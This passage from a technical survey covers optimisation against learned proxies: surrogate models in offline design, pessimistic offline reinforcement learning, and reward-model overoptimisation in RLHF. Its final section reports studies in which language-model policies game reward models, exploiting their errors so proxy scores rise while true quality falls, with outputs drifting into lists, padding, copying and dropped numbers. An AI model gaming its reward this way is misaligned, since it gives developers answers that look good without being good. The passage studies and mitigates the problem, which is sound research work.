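If the errors have a known, thin-tailed distribution, a bound that holds for every candidate at once need not be much wider than a bound for one. With normal errors, a single candidate's estimate has a 95% chance of being no more than 1.6 standard deviations above the true value. For 1,000 candidates all to stay within the limit with at least the same probability, the limit must be 3.9 standard deviations, and for a million it must be 5.3. However, the standard deviation is hard to know at the points the search reaches.

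Ensemble disagreement is a poor basis for such a bound when the members share errors. In the table of four judges, at a correlation of 0.5, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.79 and the square root of the average disagreement is 0.61. At a correlation of 0.9, these figures are 0.96 and 0.27. The penalty would have to multiply the spread by 1.3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second just to match one standard deviation of the error, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which factor is right. Even a factor that is right on average may be wrong at the points a search selects.

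### Mixtures of imperfect proxies

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019) argues that Bayesian uncertainty about the objective does not avoid the problem, even though it replaces one proxy with many possibilities. A weighted average of several approximately correct objectives is still only approximately correct, so if such objectives are unsafe to optimise hard, the average is too. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but there is no clear reason to expect that it would never fail.

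Suppose there are three possible objectives, each scored from 0 to 1, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Plan A scores 0.5 on all three. Plan B scores 0 on the most probable objective and 1 on the other two. Plan B's expected score is 0.6 and Plan A's is 0.5, so a search for the highest expected score picks Plan B. If the most probable objective is the true one, the chosen plan is worthless. Demski concludes that, without further assumptions, the true objective is sure to influence the result only if its probability is above one half.

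A pessimist who compared the plans by their lowest scores would choose plan A, but this protects against a bad result only if the true objective is among the three. Demski's broader point is about this assumption, called realisability, which many Bayesian guarantees need. It plays the same role as the requirement that U hold everywhere. If every member of an ensemble gives plans a higher score for a feature that has no real worth, the ensemble excludes the true objective, and taking the lowest score among its members does not add it.

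Demski also withdraws the claim in *Embedded Agency* that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional failure, where selection favours noise in the proxy. He now thinks calibrated learning, which corrects estimates that have repeatedly turned out too high, is a better remedy. But it can correct only the kinds of estimate that have come up often, so extreme predictions remain a concern. In his view, a more accurate account of uncertainty justifies only a limited increase in optimisation pressure.

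Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied in the comments that the threshold of one half depends on how much is lost when the true objective is neglected. In the example above, if plan B scored −10 on the most probable objective, its average would be −3.4 and plan A would have the higher average. Armstrong argued that human values may have such steep losses, and that including this knowledge would make a search more cautious. He agreed that the method needs the true objective among its possibilities, but his own approach is meant to ensure this by defining people's preferences through the process that constructs them. Demski accepted that further assumptions could help, such as that objectives fitted to the same data should agree on many plans, but he doubted that this would be enough.

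### When the argument fails

The argument that a search ends where the signal is weakest needs candidates that the proxy overrates and the signal misses, and a search able to find them. It fails under any of the following conditions:

- The search does not use the signal, the signal rises with the error, and people treat an alarm as a reason to stop. If they discard the flagged winner and move to the next candidate, the argument applies again.
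- The error bound holds throughout the region searched. Known limits on how fast the true value can change may provide such a bound. If a molecule's measured strength is 6 and strength changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a molecule two units away must have a strength between 4 and 8, whatever a network predicts. Such limits are rarely available for photographs or written answers.
- The candidates that the signal misses do not outscore the good ones. A detector with a few random misses is then about as reliable for the winner as for any other candidate.
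- The search has too little freedom to reach the signal's failures. A list of 200 molecules from a catalogue, for example, may contain none. Fort's results at low resolution are consistent with this.
- An exact outside check decides which candidates to accept. A proof checker that rejects every invalid proof leaves the search no false proofs to exploit, even if all the networks that rank the proofs share the same errors.

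## What happens when designs and plans are optimised in a learned model?

Engineers often have records of past designs and their measured results, but cannot afford new measurements while they search for a better design. Offline model-based optimisation works from the records alone. A neural network, called the surrogate, learns to predict the measured value f(x) of a design x, and a search then looks for the design with the highest prediction. The usual search is gradient ascent on the prediction f̂, starting from a measured design and taking steps of size η:

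$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x \hat f(x_t)$$

The design may be a protein sequence, the composition of a superconductor or the body of a simulated robot. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "objective hacking" for searches that exploit the surrogate's errors in regions without data. When new measurements are possible, a search may try uncertain designs to learn about them, but an offline search usually has to avoid them.

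The records can still lead to a better design than any they contain. Suppose a robot's speed is the sum of a contribution from its legs and one from its trunk. One measured robot gets 8 from its legs and 2 from its trunk, and another gets 3 and 7, so both have a speed of 10. A surrogate that has learned the two contributions separately can propose the first robot's legs with the second's trunk, for a speed of 15.

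### Leaving the data or staying near it

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of eight such problems. Each method receives a fixed dataset and proposes 128 designs. Its score is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. On the benchmark's scale, the worst design in a larger hidden dataset scores 0 and the best scores 1, but a new design can score above 1. The table compares gradient ascent on one network, gradient ascent on the lowest prediction of five networks, and conservative objective models (COMs), which are described below.

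| Task | Best design in the data | One network | Lowest of five | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 (DNA, 8 letters) | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| TF Bind 10 (DNA, 10 letters) | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.649 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL (molecules) | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.653 | 0.633 |
| NAS (network architectures) | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.439 |
| Ant (robot body) | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
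| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Hopper (robot controller) | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 2.056 |

On the Ant task, gradient ascent started from the 128 best measured robots and took 200 steps, each meant to make the robot faster. The best of the 128 results scored 0.293, about half the score of the best starting robot. Using the lowest prediction from five networks raised the best result to 0.479, still below the best starting robot. This suggests that the networks shared many of their errors.

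The same procedure more than doubled the dataset's best score on TF Bind 8. That dataset contains about half of all possible eight-letter sequences, so no sequence is far from a measured one. The Ant dataset has 25,009 robots in a space of 60 continuous dimensions, which leaves far more room for errors.

Keeping the search close to the data is a simple precaution, but it also rules out most improvements, because the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data or beyond it. Distance from the data is also a poor guide to quality. Trabucco and colleagues found that slightly changing the angle of one leg can ruin an otherwise good design for the D'Kitty robot, and that designs drawn at random from the whole design space mostly score worse than those in the datasets. A useful method therefore has to move away from the data in some directions but not others, without measurements to show which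 directions are better.

The benchmark scores have two limitations. For ChEMBL and Superconductor, the "true" value comes from another learned model, a random forest, because measuring new materials would be too expensive. A design could therefore score well because of the random forest's errors. The score also counts only the best of 128 designs, so a method can score well even if the other 127 are useless. Someone who can build only one design would care more about how often the method's top choice fails.

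### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate to give low predictions in the places a search would reach. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take measured designs from the dataset and run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each on the current surrogate.
2. Compute the surrogate's average prediction for the resulting designs and its average prediction for the measured ones.
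3. Adjust the surrogate to fit the measured values while lowering the first average and raising the second.

With D as the distribution of measured designs and μ as the distribution of designs at the end of the climbs, the training loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)$$

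Lowering predictions only at the ends of the climbs would also pull down the predictions for nearby measured designs, and the last term counteracts this. To see the effect, imagine a surrogate that could set its prediction for each design separately. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

$$\hat f(x)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)}-1\right)$$

If α is 0.5 and climbs end at a design three times as often as it appears in the data, the prediction for that design falls by 1. Designs that the climbs move away from get slightly inflated predictions, but the search is unlikely to return to them. For a design that never appears in the data, the formula sets no lower limit on the prediction, which stays finite only because a real network is smooth.

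The method is similar to ACET, Hein and colleagues' training against confident predictions on noise. In COMs, the final search also takes 50 steps, to stay in the region where training has lowered the predictions. A rule adjusts α during training to keep the average prediction after climbing at most a fixed amount above the average for measured designs. Trabucco and colleagues used one limit for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones, because an offline user has no measurements to tune it with.

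With a large enough α and some smoothness assumptions, the average prediction at the ends of the climbs is provably no higher than the average true value there. This bound is weaker than the pessimism guarantee requires, because the prediction for the chosen design can be far too high even when the average is not.

In the original comparison on seven tasks, COMs had an average normalised score of 0.985, while the next best method, gradient ascent on the mean of an ensemble, reached 0.852. In the later Design-Bench runs shown above, COMs were the only one of the three methods to improve on the best measured design in every task. But on Superconductor they scored 0.439, while ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.518, presumably because the penalty kept the search from making changes that would have helped.

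### Ranking designs instead of predicting their values

For a search to find the best design, the surrogate only has to rate that design highest. If a surrogate outputs f(x)³ instead of f(x), its predictions are badly wrong but its highest-rated design is the same. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, tested whether surrogates with lower prediction error lead to better final designs. They trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each and measured the squared error on high-scoring designs outside the training data. They then correlated the surrogates' ranking by error with their ranking by final design. A correlation of 1 would mean that more accurate surrogates always led to better designs.

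The correlation was 0.23 on D'Kitty and −0.24 on TF Bind 8. Replacing squared error with a measure of ranking quality raised the correlations to 0.64 and 0.52. For each number k, this measure takes the share of the true top k designs that are also in the surrogate's top k, then averages these shares over all k. Ranking quality thus predicted success better, but computing it required the true values of designs outside the training data, which an offline user doesn't have.

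Their method, RaM, trains the surrogate with a ranking loss. A simple loss of this type compares two measured designs, of which x₁ is the better, and equals

$$\max\big(0,\;\beta-(\hat f(x_1)-\hat f(x_2))\big)$$

The loss is zero when the prediction for the better design exceeds the prediction for the worse one by at least the margin β. With β = 0.4, predictions of 1.2 for the better design and 1.0 for the worse one give a loss of 0.2. This loss does not fix the scale of the predictions, so RaM standardises them before gradient ascent.

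Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, give a theory of when ranking can succeed. They define the error as the probability that the surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. Their upper bound on this error adds the ranking loss on the training data, two standard terms for the flexibility of the network and the size of the sample, and

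$$L\,\big(W_1(\rho_{\text{good}},\mu_{\text{good}})+W_1(\rho_{\text{rest}},\mu_{\text{rest}})\big)$$

Here ρ_good is the distribution of truly near-optimal designs, and μ_good is the distribution of designs used as the better one in training. The other two distributions are defined the same way for worse designs. W₁ is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the design. More data of the same kind shrinks the sampling term but not the term containing W₁. For example, if the best measured proteins differ from the best possible ones at ten positions, a million more measurements of similar proteins would not close that gap.

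Lyu and colleagues conclude that offline optimisation is unreliable when good designs lie far from the data. The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so a large mismatch allows a large error but doesn't guarantee one. Their experiment with the Branin function, a standard test function of two variables, is better evidence. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs, and every method's ranking error increased as the evaluation included designs farther from the data.

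The theory also motivated distribution-aware ranking (DAR), which changes the training pairs. Most pairs compare a design from the top 20% of the data with one from the rest, so less of the surrogate's training goes to ordering bad designs. The next table shows the paper's scores for RaM and DAR beside the earlier Design-Bench scores for COMs.

| Task | Best design in the data | COMs | RaM | DAR |
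|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.944 | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.949 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.514 | 0.506 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.730 | 0.675 | 0.686 |

DAR had the best average rank among the seven methods from 2024 or later that Lyu and colleagues compared. But its advantage over COMs, which are several years older, is clear only on Superconductor. The other differences are small or, on TF Bind 10, well within the variation between runs. A ranking loss does not remove the extrapolation problem, because a surrogate can rank every measured design correctly and still give its highest score to an unmeasured design that doesn't work.

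### Auditing a surrogate before trusting it

Some laboratories now use surrogates to grade candidates as well as to propose them, and treat the predictions as measurements. In an August 2026 preprint, *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao ask what evidence would justify this. They prove that a surrogate can explain almost all the variation in the true values and still pick the worst candidate available, because a single large overestimate hardly affects an average but determines which candidate ranks first.

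They propose to audit the selection procedure instead of the average prediction. An auditor draws a pool of candidates, measures only the one the surrogate ranks highest, and repeats this with new pools. If the top-ranked candidate fell short of its prediction in at least 1% of pools, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 rounds would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 rounds without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

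Testing random candidates is much less efficient than testing the chosen ones. When the surrogate selects from a pool of 100, a flaw that affects one candidate in 10,000 could spoil up to 1% of selections if the surrogate always prefers the flawed candidate. Ruling this out by random testing would take about 30,000 measurements. Testing the chosen candidates takes fewer, but it shows only that they are as good as predicted. Any audit would need many measurements to show that the surrogate has not overlooked a much better candidate, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

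Ma and Zhao tested this on three tasks for which every candidate has a known value: 1,152 settings of one learning algorithm, 576 settings of another, and 15,625 neural-network architectures. Two linear surrogates trained the same way overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the allowed margin. When each was used to select the highest-scoring candidate from pools of 1,000, the first never failed and the second always did. Testing on random candidates could not have distinguished them, because the outcome depended on whether the errors fell on the highest-ranked candidates.

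Across 432 surrogates, a statistic based on the favourites had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with selection quality, depending on the task and the training data. With only 120 audit rounds, the range was 0.80 to 0.94. The usual accuracy measure, R², fell as low as 0.33 on the architectures. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that some of this advantage is automatic, because the audit imitates the selection process whose quality it predicts.

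An audit applies only to one trained surrogate and one way of generating candidates, so retraining the surrogate or changing the source of candidates makes it out of date. In these experiments, the candidates were random draws from a fixed list. Gradient ascent generates its own candidates, so an auditor would have to run the entire search many times and measure its results.

### Conformal prediction for designed inputs

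Conformal prediction gives a range of plausible values for each design, whereas an audit gives one failure rate for a whole procedure. The ordinary conformal guarantee does not cover selected inputs. In Ma and Zhao's tests, a conformal lower limit meant to fail at most 20% of the time failed for up to 99% of the selected candidates. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to inputs that a trained model has chosen.

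The training data influence which proteins the engineer tests. If measurement noise makes one protein look unusually bright, the model will predict that similar proteins are bright too, and the next design will probably resemble it. The designed protein therefore has a different distribution from the training proteins and depends on their measured values, although the relationship between a protein and its brightness stays the same. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

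Their correction uses weights. Let p(x) be the probability with which the original experiment sampled protein x, and let p̃_D(x) be the probability that the design procedure would propose x after training on the dataset D. The weight is

$$v(x;D)=\frac{\tilde p_D(x)}{p(x)}$$

To decide whether a value y is plausible for a designed protein, the method takes these steps:

1. Add the designed protein to the n measured ones, as if its measured value had been y.
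2. For each of these n + 1 proteins, train a model on the other n. Record the model's error on the protein left out, and the weight v that the design procedure would give it.
3. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and find the error level below which 90% of the weight lies.
4. Keep y if the designed protein's error is no higher than this level.

Each training protein's weight depends on how likely the procedure would have been to design that protein if it had been missing from the training data. Proteins that the procedure would probably have designed count more, because the model's errors on them are the best evidence about its errors on designs. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting range contains the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever model the engineer uses, provided that the original experiment could have sampled every protein the procedure might design.

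The range becomes unlimited when the design is too unusual. Suppose there are 99 measured proteins with a weight of 1 each. A designed protein with a weight of 1 has 1% of the total, but one with a weight of more than 11 has over 10%. Step 4 then accepts every value of y, because even the largest possible error falls within the 90% level. An unlimited range is correct when the data cannot support a prediction, but it doesn't help the engineer choose a design.

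The first experiments used all 8,192 combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Every combination had been measured in the laboratory, so the true value of any design was known. Fannjiang and colleagues trained linear models on 96, 192 or 384 proteins and sampled designs with probability proportional to e^(λ × prediction), so a larger λ meant a stronger preference for high predictions. The 90% ranges for blue brightness contained the true value in about 90% of 2,000 trials, and never in more than 92.4%, so they were not much wider than necessary. But with 96 training proteins and λ = 6, many ranges covered every brightness in the dataset.

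Red brightness was harder to predict, and the ranges helped to show how hard to search. The average prediction kept rising with λ, so the predictions alone gave no reason to stop. Beyond λ = 2, however, the lower end of the range became less likely to exceed the brightness of one parent protein.

A second experiment used a neural network trained on more than seven million variants of a virus shell protein, which gene therapies use to deliver DNA. The ranges again contained the true value about 90% of the time. Almost none of the ranges were infinite up to λ = 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7.

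The guarantee holds on average over training sets and designs. It doesn't cover the further selection an engineer makes by generating a thousand designs and building the one with the highest lower limit. The method also needs the probability of each design, which is easy to compute for designs sampled in this way. With gradient ascent, the engineer would have to estimate the probabilities by running the search many times.

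### Why value errors grow in offline reinforcement learning

A plan involves many decisions, and errors can pass from one decision to another. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action a in each state s and receives a reward r. Many methods train a network Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward after taking that action, with rewards counting less the later they arrive. If s′ is the next state and γ the discount per step, the training target is

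$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

In offline reinforcement learning, the data are a fixed log of states, actions and rewards, such as a record of how people drove a car. The training target for each state includes the network's own prediction for the best action in the next state. That action is the one with the highest predicted value among all actions, including those that never appear in the log for that state. As in the optimiser's curse, choosing the highest prediction tends to select an action whose value the network overestimates. That overestimate then becomes part of the target for the previous state.

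Suppose there is one state, the logged action earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, and γ is 0.9. The logged action's true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that the network always rates an unlogged, worthless action 5% above the logged one. If Q is the network's estimate for the logged action, the training target becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1.05 × Q, and Q settles at 18.2. If the network rates the unlogged action 12% higher, Q grows without limit because 0.9 × 1.12 is greater than 1. In design optimisation, a 5% overestimate would have stayed at 5%. An offline method can't correct its estimate by trying the unlogged action and finding it worthless, as a robot that could act would.

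Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum over actions, so training lowers the value of whichever action is rated highest and raises the value of the logged action. The values of unlogged actions then stay low unless the data support higher ones. Trabucco and colleagues based COMs on this method, replacing actions with designs.

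### Planning in a learned model with a penalty

Another approach trains a model of the world that predicts the next state and the reward, and then trains a policy on imagined experience. The policy can exploit errors in this model, for example by driving through a wall that the model does not represent. Two methods from 2020 address this with an uncertainty signal. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues) replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

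$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where u estimates the error of the world model. MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues) uses a threshold. If the members of an ensemble of world models disagree by more than a fixed amount about what an action does, the imagined episode ends there with a large negative reward.

Both methods are guaranteed to be pessimistic if the uncertainty signal u bounds the model's error. In practice, u is a heuristic. MOPO's ensemble members each predict a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest of these spreads. By the usual definitions, this estimates aleatoric uncertainty, although the penalty is meant to reflect epistemic uncertainty. MOPO still worked well on simulated robots.

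### Ensembles of value networks

One can also apply pessimism directly to the values, by training several Q networks and using the lowest prediction. More networks make the penalty larger. If the predictions for an action are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is 3.0 below. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, found that this simple method did very well on simulated walking and running, although some tasks needed as many as 500 networks. Training the networks to respond differently to changes in the action reduced that number considerably.

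Some methods train every network in an ensemble on the same target, which is calculated from the ensemble's lowest prediction. This target is pessimistic, but *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing it can make the networks' estimates optimistic. This can happen because a network's predictions for different actions are linked, so lowering one may raise another.

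Suppose the networks' predictions average 10 for each of two unlogged actions, A and B, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 3 for B. Suppose also that whenever training lowers the target based on B by one unit, each network's prediction for A rises by half a unit. A shared target one standard deviation below the mean lowers the target based on B by 3 units, from 10 to 7. Every network's prediction for A then rises by 1.5, so their average becomes 11.5 and their standard deviation stays at 1. The pessimistic estimate for A is now 10.5, which is higher than the original average of 10.

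If each network instead learns from its own prediction for B, the average for A stays at 10. The networks' disagreement about B, which a shared target would remove, carries over to A and increases the standard deviation to √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8, so the pessimistic estimate is 8.2.

Ghasemipour and colleagues' own method keeps the networks and their targets completely separate, and applies pessimism only when it trains the policy. It did much better than earlier methods on mazes in which a simulated ant has to combine parts of different logged routes. Ensembles whose members share most of their parameters need less computation, but did not match it. An and colleagues' results on walking and running show that shared targets are not always harmful, but a user has no simple way of knowing beforehand whether they will hurt performance on a given task.

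### Failures first blamed on model error

The penalties in MOPO and MOReL are based on the assumption that offline planning fails because the learned model of the world is wrong. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. The existing methods then failed completely, even though removing all model error should have improved their performance.

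The cause is the length of the imagined episodes. To keep model errors from accumulating, these methods start from logged states and imagine only a few steps, say five. Some states can be reached in five steps but no fewer. They appear only at the end of an episode, so training uses their values in the targets for earlier states but never updates those values directly. Any overestimate of them spreads to earlier states, just as an overestimate of an unlogged action does.

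This also explains why penalties on model uncertainty had seemed to work. The states at the edge tend to be far from the data, where the learned model is uncertain, so the penalty discouraged the policy from going there. The uncertainty signal measured error in the model, but the penalty helped by preventing errors in the values. With a perfect model, the uncertainty is zero everywhere, so the penalty disappears and the overestimates remain. Sims and colleagues instead applied pessimism to the values, using an ensemble of Q networks, and their method worked with both the learned model and the true simulator.

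## What happens when a language model is trained against a learned reward?

A reward model does for a language model's answers what a surrogate does for designs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. It gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the fit assumes that

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

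where σ is the sigmoid function. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one prompt would change nothing.

The policy starts as a language model π₀ that developers have already trained on example answers. Further training changes it into a policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big]-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

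where c sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The experiments below mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes many small updates. Some use best-of-n sampling instead, which leaves the policy unchanged.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring how true quality changes during this process would take very many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this by treating a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

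Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, closely followed these two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Each curve has its own α and β. Overoptimisation starts where the curve's derivative is zero. For best-of-n this is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 with a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. If the best of 60,000 were chosen instead, the gold score would fall to 1.16. Halving β would double the peak score and quadruple the divergence at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

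Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They attribute β mostly to extremal failure, in which the proxy breaks down outside its training data. Independent, normally distributed noise alone could not have made the gold score fall.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data did not change it. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and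 gold scores were also almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, though the comparison covered only these two sizes.

The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping, and warn that the result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so a divergence of 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

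Because the gold model's scores are correct by definition, the experiment cannot show what happens when human raters choose answers that only look good.

Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 replacing gold scores. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law also includes the amount of preference data, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments.

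### Whether the true reward turns only once

If the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can look for that peak and stop there. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem about methods that sample n answers and choose among them by proxy score. They state that as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

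The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose answers are good if their proxy scores are in the bottom half or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and bad otherwise. A single random answer is good 51% of the time, the best of 10 by proxy score is good 10% of the time, the best of 1,000 is good 90% of the time, and the best of 100,000 is almost never good. The average true reward therefore changes direction twice as the number of samples grows. The result does hold for best-of-n if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is plausible for many reward models but needs checking.

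Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer rule, which picks each of the n answers with probability proportional to e^(λr). With two answers that score 3 and 1, it picks the first 88% of the time if λ is 1 and 55% of the time if λ is 0.1. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the n or λ at which the true reward peaks. It needs a set of answers whose proxy and true scores are both known.

### Ensembles against a gold model

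A developer without true scores might use disagreement between reward models as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Their ensembles had five reward models, all built on the same pretrained language model and trained on the same comparisons. The members differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r₅:

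- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

They ran each experiment once with the gold model's labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score or the variance penalty did not lead to overoptimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy.

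Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a score, which depend on where the scale's zero is. The table shows how often, with noisy labels, an ensemble's final answer had a higher gold score than a single reward model's.

| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
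| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For best-of-n, averaging produced most of the benefit, and the penalty for disagreement added little. For PPO, which moves the policy much further, the penalty produced about half of the benefit or more.

Penalising variance or using the lowest score reduced overoptimisation under PPO but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty (c = 0.01) removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed c = 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was clearly lower. These results are somewhat optimistic for all the methods, because Coste and colleagues chose each method's KL penalty by its final gold score, which a developer would not have.

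They also tracked how much the reward models disagreed. When PPO maximised the mean, the variance between the models rose to between 2.5 and 3 times its starting value. With the penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. Rising disagreement was therefore a warning sign when PPO did not take it into account. Penalising the disagreement improved the gold score, so the policy was not simply replacing errors that the models disagreed on with equally bad errors that they shared.

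### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each version for each of three tasks, giving 25 per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

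On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. The largest ones agreed with the human preference between two Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks with preference data. The model that made the choice rated the chosen answers highest, models from the same pretraining run rated them lower, and models from other runs rated them lower still. Training a policy with reinforcement learning reduced agreement between the reward models further, most when the KL penalty was weak.

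Reward models from one pretraining run thus share errors that models from other runs do not, so ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. For the largest models on the Reddit task, the best-of-n answers beat the original policy's answers 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. These comparisons were scored by a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences. The method of combining the ensemble's scores mattered little, though taking the mean was usually the best option or close to it, and taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the alternatives.

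With reinforcement learning, the larger judge's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from five pretraining runs, and for those ensembles only with the smallest models. But the larger judge may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. The answers showed more overoptimisation when they were judged by PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data.

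Five faults appeared even with the best ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found them by comparing the trained policies' answers with the preference data:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also doubled on a measure of copying, the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in the summary and the post, with gaps allowed.
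- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers.

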